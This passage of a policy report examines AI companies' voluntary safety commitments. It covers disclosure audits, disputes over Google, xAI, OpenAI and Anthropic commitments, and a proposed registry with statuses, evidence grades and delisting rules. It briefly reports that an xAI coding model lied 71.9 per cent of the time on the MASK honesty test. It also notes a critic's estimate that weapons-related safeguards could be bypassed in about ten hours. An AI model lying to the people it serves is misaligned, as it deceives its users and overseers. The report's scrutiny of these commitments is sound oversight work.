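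The measured disclosure rate also depends on whether an audit counts companies or models. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, which found that 3 of 13 Chinese developers, or 23 per cent, had published results of risk evaluations. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted models instead, as reported in China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Nine Chinese companies released 857 models between 2021 and mid-September 2026, and 31 of these, or 3.6 per cent, had a published safety result that could be matched to the model. For nine models, or 1.1 per cent of the total, a result was available by the day of launch.

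A developer that publishes one evaluation and then releases 50 models without any would count as a success in the first survey and as a near-total failure in the second. Counting by release is more informative for a promise to test models before deployment. But SemiAnalysis included many releases from before the Seoul summit, and only two of the nine companies it covered, Z.ai and MiniMax, signed the commitments there. Its 3.6 per cent figure is therefore not a compliance rate for the Seoul commitments. The companies may also have run tests that they did not publish.

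### Comparison with the Global Compact

About 70 per cent of Global Compact members with a report due in 2025 filed it on time. The nearest equivalent for the Seoul commitments is that 12 of 20 signatories (60 per cent) had published a framework by March 2025, the month after the deadline.

The gap between those two rates means little, because there are only 20 Seoul signatories and each accounts for five percentage points. Counting IBM and Samsung would raise the Seoul rate to 70 per cent and close the gap. If the 20 companies are treated as a sample of those that might sign such a pledge, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 39 to 78 per cent. The Compact's rate, based on thousands of companies, falls well inside that range.

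The Compact and the Seoul commitments differ more in what happened after the deadline. In the Compact, 62 per cent of the companies still late at the end of August 2025 had left the late list by the end of December, most of them presumably by filing. At that rate, about five of the eight late Seoul signatories would have published within four months, but none did between March and December 2025. If each had independently had a 62 per cent chance of publishing, the chance that none would publish would have been less than 1 in 2,000.

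One possible reason is the threat of delisting, which the Seoul signatories do not face. But a safety framework is also much harder to write than a Compact report, because a company without one may have to decide for the first time which risks it would refuse to take. Some of the eight may also believe that they build no models dangerous enough to need a framework. The comparison doesn't show how much each of these explanations contributes.

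Company size does not explain which Seoul signatories published a framework. IBM and Samsung, two of the largest, had not published a full one by December 2025, while Magic, a small start-up, had. In the Compact, by contrast, large companies are better at filing reports. Because no registrar was asking the Seoul signatories for a framework, some large companies apparently saw no need to write one.

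## What happened when AI companies missed or changed commitments

Several disputes from 2025 and 2026 give some evidence of how companies respond when someone points out a gap, because critics complained in public and most of the companies answered. Audits can show how many documents are missing, but they reveal little about these responses.

### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

At the Seoul summit, Google promised to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks, and to say whether outsiders such as government institutes had helped test them. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document where developers usually summarise their safety tests.

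Journalists asked why Google had not published a model card. On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, a Google product director, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", that Google had already run safety tests, and that a model card would follow at the full launch. But according to TIME, Google had opened the model to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people, days before Doshi's statement. On 9 April, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that critics thought Google had broken its promises.

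Google published the model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. On 28 April it added 17 pages of detail, including a finding of "significant" but not yet dangerous improvement in areas such as hacking. It mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

In August, 60 British legislators signed an open letter published by PauseAI, a campaign group. They called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for safety reports, and to name its testers.

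Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. It had earlier not answered a press question about government testing, but it told TIME that the testers included the UK AI Security Institute and three private groups. The institute received the model only after Google had released it.

The Seoul commitments set no deadline for reports on individual models, so it is hard to show that Google broke them. Even PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* accuses Google of violating "the spirit" of one commitment. The complaint about testers is stronger because Google took five months to name any. However, a promise to explain how outsiders take part does not clearly require naming them.

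A similar dispute followed in February 2026, when Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3. The updated mode scored 84.6 per cent on one reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities", and the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety policies, asked where the evaluations for this update were.

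Google answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that it had run further tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. If so, the public waited one week for the report instead of three, but Google had again released a model before documenting it.

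### xAI's missed dates and its limit on lying

Like every Seoul signatory, xAI promised a safety framework by February 2025. That month it published a draft, which by Gallagher's account consisted largely of placeholders, and set a deadline of 10 May for the final version. The Midas Project noticed when xAI missed that deadline, and Wiggers (2025) reported it three days later in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*. In July xAI released its Grok 4 model without a safety report, according to Fortune (2025). It published a fuller framework in August, six months after the Seoul deadline.

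That framework contained an unusually clear limit. xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 per cent of the time on that test. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger when it carries out tasks by itself, as coding models often do.

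Critics could make this case only because xAI had published both a numerical limit and a score. It would have been much harder to show that a company with a vaguer limit had exceeded it. xAI's later model Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49 per cent, just inside the limit. xAI may have worked to keep the score within the limit, but a single result this close could also be chance.

On 30 December 2025 xAI revised the framework again. The new version, xAI (2025), states that it complies with California's transparency law for frontier AI, which took effect two days later. Another version, xAI (2026), took effect on 30 June 2026.

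### Signatories that published nothing

Several other signatories also missed the deadline for publishing frameworks. On 19 February 2025, The Midas Project (2025) announced that most of the original 16 signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept their promise. Although METR's list made the remaining gaps easy to see, eight of the 20 signatories still had no full framework in December 2025.

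After Mistral received a failing grade in the 2026 AI Safety Index, it told Axios that such reports penalise open models. It argued that its customers can download and adapt its models to build in the safety controls they need. That may be a fair complaint about the grade, but it does not explain the missing framework, since Meta published one and also released models that anyone could download.

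The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) offers a possible reason the Chinese signatories did not write the frameworks they had promised. China already regulates advanced AI, so its companies rely less on self-governance. They might therefore see a voluntary framework as unnecessary.

The companies do not seem to have suffered for missing or changing their commitments. Mistral joined the Paris Call in November 2026, although it had not published a framework by June of that year. Nothing suggests that the hosts asked for one before accepting Mistral's signature.

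### OpenAI's disputed clause

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity in its own framework. Critics argued that the framework required safeguards at that level against misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI conceded on page 29 of its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard.

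OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods. It said it had no robust way to measure that ability. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, found the clause unambiguous. OpenAI had used a related defence in 2025, when it published no safety report for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was not "a frontier model".

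In most of these disputes, the two sides agreed on the facts but disagreed about whether the promise applied. Google argued over what counts as a full release, xAI over which models its limit covered, and OpenAI over what its own clause meant. The company's reading prevails by default because, as Gallagher points out, no independent body can settle such a question before the company releases the model.

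### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first safety framework from a leading AI company, and several competitors copied its design. It set out the safeguards required at each level of dangerous capability. According to a passage quoted by PC Gamer, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of stronger models if safety work falls behind.

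On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with a version that no longer contained this commitment. The announcement, Anthropic (2026), gives three main reasons:

- The capability levels turned out to be blurry. Anthropic's models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing does not prove that the risk is high. Laboratory trials take so long that stronger models exist before they finish.
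- American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and federal safety rules had made little progress.
- One company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that securing a model against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

Competition led to all three. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not bind itself alone while its competitors were "blazing ahead".

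Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, adds another reason in Karnofsky (2026), *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next levels within two years. He thought that meeting the requirements would then mean a pause, possibly of years, so the people assessing the models felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models fell short of those levels. He does not think anyone made an unreasonable call. But when a company polices its own promise, the harder the promise is to keep, the stronger the company's motive to decide that the conditions for it have not arisen.

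Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It also promised a public report on its models' risks every three to six months and a "roadmap" of safety goals on which it would publicly grade itself. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic used to plan future safeguards by starting from demanding ones, which it could relax if competitors did less. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

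Objections continued for months. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends reversing the "walk-back on pause commitments". On 18 November the nonprofit Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories declared that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the organisers cited the February decision as one of their main charges. The signatories also accused Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges", but "quietly" is a poor description of the February change, which Anthropic announced on its website with its reasons.

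Investors still bought the company's shares after the statement. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public the next day and raised more than $81 billion, a record.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Its shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), so investors apparently did not see a short delay as a disaster. But one morning's trading in a newly listed share proves little, and the old policy could have required a far longer pause.

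Anthropic paused after giving up its commitment to pause. Without that commitment, it chose when to pause and for how long, and outsiders have no stated condition under which to expect another pause.

### Revising a promise and breaking one

A company can be said to break a promise if it acts against the version in force at the time, and to revise it if it changes the text first. By this test, Anthropic revised its policy, because it says it changed the text before reaching the levels that would have required a pause. xAI seems to have broken its promise, because it released a model above its limit while that limit was still in force. The Google and OpenAI cases depend on how one reads the wording.

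Karnofsky argues that people should judge a revision on its merits and not assume that any loosening is dishonourable. He reasons that a rigid promise may turn out to be bad for safety, and that companies will be slow to fix their mistakes if they fear being attacked for every change. Williams and Freund reach a similar conclusion more reluctantly. They compare three options for Anthropic's promise to pause: keeping it and falling behind, keeping it on paper and invoking an exception when the time came, or dropping it openly. They prefer the last, partly because they had always thought Anthropic was unlikely to really pause.

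Anthropic's written promise was always conditional. The 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the second version widened this exception to cover a competitor about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards.

Some people had relied on a stronger promise than the written one. A critic commenting on Karnofsky's post recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments. They have a point if a company's promise includes what its staff lead others to believe, as a promise between two people would.

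Anthropic explained its changes publicly, as the Seoul text of the UK and Republic of Korea governments requires. But that text lets companies revise only how they meet the agreed outcomes. A framework that no longer provides for stopping arguably abandons the promise in paragraph IV not to build or release a model above the company's thresholds. Anthropic has not renounced its Seoul signature, however, and could say it is still bound by the commitments.

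When a company revises a promise openly, people can stop relying on it and press for something else, such as a law, but they still lose the protection it gave them. If a company can always revise a promise shortly before it becomes hard to keep, the promise offers little protection when it matters most. Karnofsky replies that this revision took about a year of effort, so it was hardly something Anthropic could do at any time. Anthropic published three more versions by the end of May 2026. It lists a marked-up comparison for each, which makes the changes easy to find, but lists none for the February version.

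### Whether any government has removed or flagged a signatory

The UK and Republic of Korea governments have not recorded any of these disputes in the update log for the Seoul list. The log contains no removal, warning or note against any company, even though xAI was six months late and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

The log covers only one list, so it does not rule out that another government has removed or flagged a company elsewhere, for instance among the signatories of the European Union's Code of Practice. No government is known to have done so in the cases described here.

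The British government was unusually well placed to comment on Gemini 2.5 Pro, because its own institute had tested the model and presumably knew when Google had provided it. The public learned the timing from Google. Ministers had no procedure for removing a company from the list, and they also had other reasons for restraint. TIME notes that the government was reported in February 2025 to have delayed its plans to regulate AI to align more closely with the Trump administration. Individual legislators did complain openly, but they had no power over the list.

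### What moved the companies

| What the company did | What came before | Other possible reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Google published a model card, April 2025 | Press reports | It had already said one would follow |
| Google named outside testers, August 2025 | The legislators' letter and questions from TIME | It may have been willing to name them earlier if pressed |
| xAI published a fuller framework, August 2025 | Reports of the missed deadline | It had promised a final version anyway |
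| xAI revised its framework, December 2025 | A California law about to take effect | It had planned regular reviews |
| Anthropic postponed training, November 2026 | Public criticism and a protest | Its chief executive already favoured a slower pace |

The law has the clearest influence, because xAI named the statute in its framework. But legal duties can also lead companies to promise less in the documents that bind them. Shortly before the California law took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with it. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with no binding safeguards. Because the two documents were separate, Anthropic could later drop its promise to pause without changing the one it had written for the law. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is also tiny for companies of this size.

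Press coverage and legislators' questions mostly led companies to disclose information. The Future of Life Institute noted in 2025 that OpenAI published its full whistleblowing policy only after journalists had revealed the policy's restrictive terms. None of the companies is known to have withdrawn a model in response to the criticism described here, and there is no sign that customers influenced the companies' responses.

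Staff may have more influence than these public disputes suggest. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that other companies become much more interested in a practice after a few candidates tell them this. He is describing his own company's strategy, so his account needs some independent support.

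Karnofsky provides the best evidence that a published promise led a company to do difficult work. He believes that without something like the old policy, Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. The work needed cooperation from many teams with other priorities, and they cooperated largely because everyone knew the company had publicly declared the goal. Norms explain this better than fear of delisting does, since no registrar was involved. But Karnofsky helped run the policy, and the critic who replied to him estimated that a determined attacker could still get past the safeguards in about ten hours.

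These cases are also a skewed sample, because each came to light only after someone looked. Joseph Miller, director of PauseAI's British branch, told TIME that the group focused on Google because its AI laboratory is in London. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool that February and published the safety report 22 days later. Google took the same time to publish its first model card, but no group of legislators is known to have written to OpenAI about its delay.

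## What a registry of AI commitments would need

Disputes like those over what Google, xAI and OpenAI had promised would be rarer if a registrar recorded, before each deadline, what the company must do to keep its promise.

The existing lists have one entry per company. But a company can publish its safety framework on time and still release a model above its own risk threshold, so a useful registry needs a separate record for each promise a company makes.

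### A record for each promise

The table shows how a registrar might have filled in one record in early December 2026. The record covers a promise, made under the White House accord, that xAI (now owned by SpaceX) will hire an external auditor. The White House announced the deadline on 3 December, and The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes its wording.

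| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact text | "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026" |
| Version | White House statement of 3 December 2026, which adds to the accord of 29 September |
| Legal entity | Space Exploration Technologies Corp. (SpaceX), if it confirms that it has taken over xAI's signature |
| Deadline | 31 December 2026 |
| Test of fulfilment | By the deadline, the company has a contract with an auditor it does not own, and the contract covers its safety controls |
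| Evidence and grade | None yet |
| Status | Not yet due |
| Assessor | None |
| Company reply | None yet |
| Change history | 29 September: Elon Musk signs for xAI, with no date set. 3 December: the White House adds a date and lists SpaceX |

The registrar should copy the text from the official document, because small differences in wording change what a company must do. In Mascellino's account, the September accord called for an independent auditor or evaluator to assess whether a company's controls work. The December wording gives the auditor the looser task of monitoring model safety and does not describe the auditor as independent. News reports can also misquote the text. Duball quotes the accord as requiring that models do not access technical systems "in intended ways", presumably a slip for "unintended".

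The registrar should keep its own copy too. The White House published the December statement on X, according to Stan, and X belongs to SpaceX, one of the companies that made the promises.

AGORA, a public database of AI laws and policies, is a partial model for such a record. Its entry *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) gives the date of the White House commitments, a summary, a link to the official source and an archived copy of the text. But the copy may leave out footnotes, which can matter. For example, the Seoul commitments state in a footnote that it should be possible to assess whether a company has breached its thresholds.

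Some promises also expire. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies intended their 2023 commitments to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. California and the European Union now regulate some of those issues, so a company could argue that its promises have lapsed, and nobody has the job of deciding whether it is right. The record should include any such condition and name the person or body that will decide whether it has been met.

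The registrar and the company would prevent the most trouble by agreeing at signing on how to test whether a commitment has been fulfilled. xAI would then have had to decide whether its limit on lying covered coding models before it had a coding model to release. Mascellino reports that the signatories of the accord agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and they could write shared tests at these meetings. They would have reason to write easy ones, though, so the registrar should make the final decision on each test and note any company that refuses to accept it.

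Evidence also needs a grade, so that readers can tell a company's own statement from an inspector's finding. Four grades would probably be enough:

1. The company states that it has kept the promise.
2. The company publishes material that outsiders can examine.
3. An independent assessor examines evidence inside the company and signs a finding.
4. A public authority with the legal power to demand evidence makes a finding.

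A promise to publish a safety framework needs only grade 2, because anyone can read the framework, but a promise to protect model weights needs at least grade 3.

A registry needs a change history because even an actively maintained list can be confusing without one. On 4 August 2025, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 26 companies that had signed the European Union's voluntary code for developers of general-purpose models. A later copy of the page lists 21, with three new names, including the image-model developer Black Forest Labs, and eight removed, including Lawise and Virtuo Turing. The page includes no explanation. The eight may have withdrawn, or the Commission may have removed them after deciding that they did not develop general-purpose models. A reader would have to compare saved copies of the page to notice that they had gone.

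### What each status means

| Status | When the registrar uses it |
|---|---|
| Not yet due | The deadline has not passed |
| Reported | The company states that it has kept the promise, but the evidence falls short of the grade the test requires |
| Fulfilled | Evidence of the required grade shows that the company has kept the promise |
| Not verifiable | The wording is too vague to test, or the assessor cannot obtain the evidence |
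| Overdue | The deadline has passed and something the company promised to make public has not appeared |
| Breached | Evidence of the required grade shows that the company acted against the promise |
| Revised | The company replaced the promise before breaching it |
| Withdrawn | The company ended its own signature |
| Delisted | The registrar ended the company's signature |

Under these definitions, xAI's release of a coding model that exceeded the company's limit on lying would probably count as "breached", with xAI's objection listed beside it. Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause would count as "revised". The registrar should publish the old and new wording together and note whether the new promise is weaker.

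A registry should show the labels "revised", "withdrawn" and "delisted" next to the last assessment, never in place of it. Otherwise a company with an overdue report could clear its record by withdrawing.

"Not verifiable" is the status most open to abuse, because a company that has broken a promise might avoid being labelled "breached" by withholding evidence. The registrar should therefore always state whether the commitment can't be verified because of vague wording, legitimate secrecy or the company's refusal to cooperate.

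### Scoring the White House deadlines

The September accord had no dates. On 3 December the six companies agreed on five dates with the White House's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The registrar could score some of the promises much more easily than others.

| Promise | Deadline | Evidence that would settle it | Can a registrar score it? |
|---|---|---|---|
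| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | The team's written duties, its start date and the name of its head | Yes for whether it exists, no for whether it is good enough |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | The auditor's name, the date of the contract and what it covers | Yes for the hiring, no for the audit |
| Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 | A public document with a date for each control | Yes, though not whether it is complete |
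| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | The standards, and proof that staff have to follow them | Only with access to the company |
| Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | The date of the meeting and the members' ties to the company | Yes for the meeting, no for the "aim" |

Only the roadmap commitment requires a company to announce anything, so the registrar can mark it "overdue" if the company has published nothing by 1 January. The registrar cannot do the same for the team or the auditor, because the company may have hired both without telling the public. The registrar would have to ask the company, and mark those two promises "not verifiable" if it did not answer.

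A company could keep several of these promises without doing much. It could rename an existing safety group as its new internal team, or sign a contract on 30 December for a one-day audit in 2028, since, as Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The record should therefore include what the contract covers, so that readers do not mistake "fulfilled" for a finding that the company's models are safe.

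The roadmap has a different weakness. The White House has not fully defined the "critical areas" in which the controls are supposed to monitor models, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report based on American coverage. Two companies could both claim to have kept the promise even if one's roadmap covered only hacking and the other's also covered biological weapons. "Minimum internal standards" is vaguer still, because each company decides what the minimum is and could meet it with a single page of rules.

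The wording about the board is the weakest. Each company "will aim to" have the committee meet by 31 January, so a company whose committee never met could still say it had tried. A registrar could record whether the committee met but could not call a missed meeting a breach. IT之家 describes this as a promise to set up the committee by that date, which is firmer than the wording The Jerusalem Post quotes. The committee also had a larger role under the September accord, in which it was to receive the auditors' reports and make sure the company fixed the problems they found.

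With public documents alone, the registrar could score one of the five promises. It could score most of the others, at least in part, if each company told it who leads the team, who the auditor is, what the contract covers, and when the committee met.

### xAI, X and SpaceX

xAI appears under different names in different places, so anyone who searched the lists for one of them would miss part of the company's record. Musk signed the accord for xAI in September, as Mascellino reports, but xAI already had a new owner. SpaceX acquired X.AI Holdings Corp. on 2 February 2026, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before a planned stock market listing. The White House named SpaceX when it announced the deadlines in December. The European Commission still lists xAI as a signatory of its code, while Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement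 powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* calls the same signatory "X", the name of the social network that xAI bought in 2025.

The choice of entity also affects what the company has to do. If only xAI made the promises, SpaceX could train its next model in another subsidiary, and the promises would not cover it. The committee of independent directors might then sit on xAI's board, although SpaceX's board controls the whole group.

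Naming SpaceX avoids this problem but raises another. According to SpaceX's filing, Musk will be able to elect a majority of its directors after the listing, and the company intends to use exemptions from some of Nasdaq's governance rules. It can still set up an independent committee, but the registrar would need to define "independent", because directors whom Musk can replace may find it hard to criticise a model he wants to release.

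Each record should give the company's full legal name and registration number, its parent, and the subsidiaries and models that the promise covers. When a signatory changes hands, the registrar could ask the new owner to accept or decline the promise within 30 days. Under that rule, SpaceX would have had to decide in early 2026 whether to take over xAI's Seoul commitments, including the promise not to release a model above its risk thresholds.

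### Who runs the registry and who pays

Governments are best placed to run a registry if the aim is to get evidence. They can pass laws that require companies to hand it over and can pay for expert help. The European Union's AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models, can draw on a panel of 60 independent scientists.

For the accord, the obvious registrar is the White House task force, which already meets the companies and sets their deadlines. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported in October that the task force had formally adopted its charter. But *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (Axios, 2026) reports that the administration missed its own deadlines, including one for the Commerce Department to publish a review of state AI laws. A registrar that misses its own deadlines is badly placed to mark companies "overdue". A future president could also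 close the task force. Trump has shown little enthusiasm for inspections, telling reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models, as Duball reports.

An industry body running the registry would have the technical knowledge, and companies would trust it with more information, but it would depend on the companies it had to judge. A nonprofit or university would be more independent, but it would have no power to demand anything from companies, and critics would look for bias in its choice of donors.

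The basic work need not cost much. If 20 companies had made 15 promises each, and two assessors each spent a day a year on every one of the 300 records, the work would take 600 working days a year, or about three full-time staff. Inspections inside companies would cost far more.

Charging signatories fees would be a fair way to spread the cost, because they benefit from being listed, but it would also give the registrar a financial reason not to remove them. If six companies paid equal fees, removing one would cut the registrar's fee income by a sixth. Companies could reduce this conflict by paying for several years in advance, with no refund if they leave. The registrar should also choose the assessors and pay them from a common fund, since an assessor who hopes for another contract from the same company has reason to be lenient.

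A nonprofit or university registrar with long-term funding from several sources seems the better choice for AI commitments, because the signatories come from many countries and governments change. Regulators could supply findings of the highest grade when the law allowed them to publish.

### Evidence that companies cannot publish

Model weights are a good example of the problem, since a company that published the details of its defences would help thieves.

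Suppose a company has promised that only staff who need access to its model weights will have it. An assessor could visit, draw a random sample of the accounts with access and ask why each person needs it. The registrar would publish only the assessor's name, the date, the sample size and the result.

The size of the sample matters. If one account in 20 has access without good reason, a check of 20 accounts would miss all such accounts about 36 per cent of the time, while a check of 60 would miss them all less than 5 per cent of the time. A reader who saw only the word "fulfilled" could not tell how thorough the check was.

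Companies can reasonably object that each additional assessor could leak confidential information, and that an assessor may later work for a competitor. Critics can object that the public has to take the assessor's word. A registrar can partly answer both objections by letting assessors read the evidence only on the company's premises and by having a second assessor repeat some of the checks.

The AI Office has more power than any voluntary registrar. It can demand documents and commission independent evaluations with access to source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. It also has a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on someone else's model, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains. But the office treats what it learns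 through these channels as confidential, so a registrar would hear of a problem only if the office published a decision or the company responsible disclosed it.

### Replies and appeals

Conflicting records of whether Z.ai had published a safety framework suggest that assessors make mistakes. A company should therefore be able to correct an error before the error harms its business, and readers should see the company's response.

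A company with good lawyers could keep a finding provisional until after a product launch or a sale of shares. The registrar can limit this delay by separating plain facts from judgements. If a company hasn't published its framework by the deadline, the registrar should list it as "overdue" the next day, until it publishes the framework. Deciding whether a model exceeded a risk threshold takes judgement, so the company might get two weeks to reply before the registrar publishes a finding.

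The registrar should publish the company's reply unedited next to the finding. If the company appeals, the appeal should be decided within a fixed time, such as 30 days, by people who took no part in the original assessment and do not work for a competitor. The record can show "under appeal" until then. A company that wins its appeal should get a correction as prominent as the original finding.

### When to delist, and how to record an exit

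Delisting protects the other signatories from sharing their reputation with a company that ignores its promises, and it is simple enough to report in a headline. But it can also cut off information about the company, because the registrar may stop checking it and the company no longer has to answer questions. The Science Based Targets initiative used to delete companies that missed its deadlines, but now keeps their names on the list with a label.

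If a registry lists only a few large AI developers, the case for keeping a company that fails to meet its commitments on the list, with its status clearly shown, is stronger than the case for removing it. A dated entry marked "breached" is more useful to the public than a missing name, and it lets the registrar report the failure without removing one of the registry's most important members.

Keeping companies indefinitely would create its own problem, because a company could collect one bad status after another and still advertise its signature. Three grounds for removal would be fairly easy to establish:

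- The company has not filed a required report several months after the deadline.
- It gave the registrar or an assessor false evidence.
- It has breached a promise and, after a fixed period, has neither corrected the problem nor published a plan to do so.

Even then, the registrar should end the company's right to call itself a signatory but keep the company's records online. The company should have to fix the original failure before it can return, since signing again would not show that the failure had been fixed.

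Withdrawals need almost as much care, because a company that expects removal can resign first. The entry should give the date the company notified the registrar, its stated reason, the status of each promise on that day and any review still open. A notice period of, say, three months would give the assessor time to finish such a review. Companies may be less willing to sign if leaving takes longer, but three months is a small burden for a company that leaves for honest reasons.

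According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, signatories to the European code can withdraw at any time, and the AI Office will review the code at least every two years and invite them to sign any updated text. A company could therefore stay on the list for the first version and never sign the next. A registry that tracked versions would show this, but a plain list of names might not.

### What could give a status consequences

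A registry status has little effect unless someone acts on it. Government purchasing is the most direct way to give it effect, because a public buyer can require suppliers to have fulfilled a particular promise before they bid. The buyer would have to cite that promise rather than the registry as a whole, or it would reward companies just for signing, as a stock index does if it checks only for membership.

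Government purchasing could make even an expensive promise worth keeping. In the invented example used earlier for the compliance condition, holding back a risky model cost a company $100 million. With an auditor, the company had a 50 per cent chance of being removed, which would cost it $40 million, so it released the model. If removal also lost it government contracts, holding back the model would be more profitable only if those contracts were worth more than $160 million in profit. That threshold would rise to $190 million if the company could resign before it was removed and so avoid the embarrassment, which accounts for $30 million of the $40 million. Resigning would not save the contracts, however, so the threat of losing them is a better deterrent than bad publicity.

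Contract rules also have drawbacks. They could shut out small developers that cannot afford an assessor, and a government that relies on one company's model may waive the rule when it matters. The registrar would also face more appeals.

Insurers could ask about a company's record before they agree to cover it, and charge more if it had breached a promise. AI companies have reason to want cover. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over a hacking incident involving its AI, and that Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". But insurers have little data on how often AI systems cause large losses, so they might struggle to set a price, and some might exclude those losses from their policies.

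Investors have so far given companies little reason to fear breaking a promise, but a company that sells shares to the public can be liable under American securities law for misleading statements in its prospectus. If SpaceX told investors that it complied with the accord while a registry listed its auditor commitment as "breached", the investors' lawyers would have a dated record to start from.

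#### The European code

The EU Code of Practice already links a list of signatories to the law. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to developers of the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, but the duties in the EU's AI Act are mandatory. Signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the code. According to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*, they also have less paperwork, and the Commission concentrates on checking whether they follow the code.

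The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission, it can demand information and access to models, require a developer to reduce a risk, and have a model withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €100 billion could therefore be fined up to €3 billion.

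This arrangement largely solves the problem of companies that resign to avoid trouble. A company that leaves the code loses the easier way to show that it complies, but it still has to comply. Meta, which never signed, is in the same position. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

As a registry, though, the Commission's page contains little information. It lists the signatories and notes that xAI signed only part of the code, but it doesn't give the status of any commitment. The Commission describes private "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as its first tool of choice. Working privately may get results faster, since a company can admit a problem without alarming its customers, but the public could see an unchanged list of names throughout. Readers could also be unsure which code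 a company has signed, because more than 180 organisations have signed a different one, on labelling AI-generated content.

#### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, makes some promises enforceable without a list of signatories. It has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Counting affiliates makes it harder for a large group to avoid the law by training its models in a small subsidiary.

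These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The framework has to describe, among other things, how the developer protects the weights of unreleased models and how it uses outside assessors. A developer that makes an important change to the framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows the framework, although the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

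SB 53 therefore gives a registrar a dated text and gives the company a legal reason to be truthful about it. A voluntary registry could also copy the law's sensible rule on secrecy. A company can black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe what it has removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

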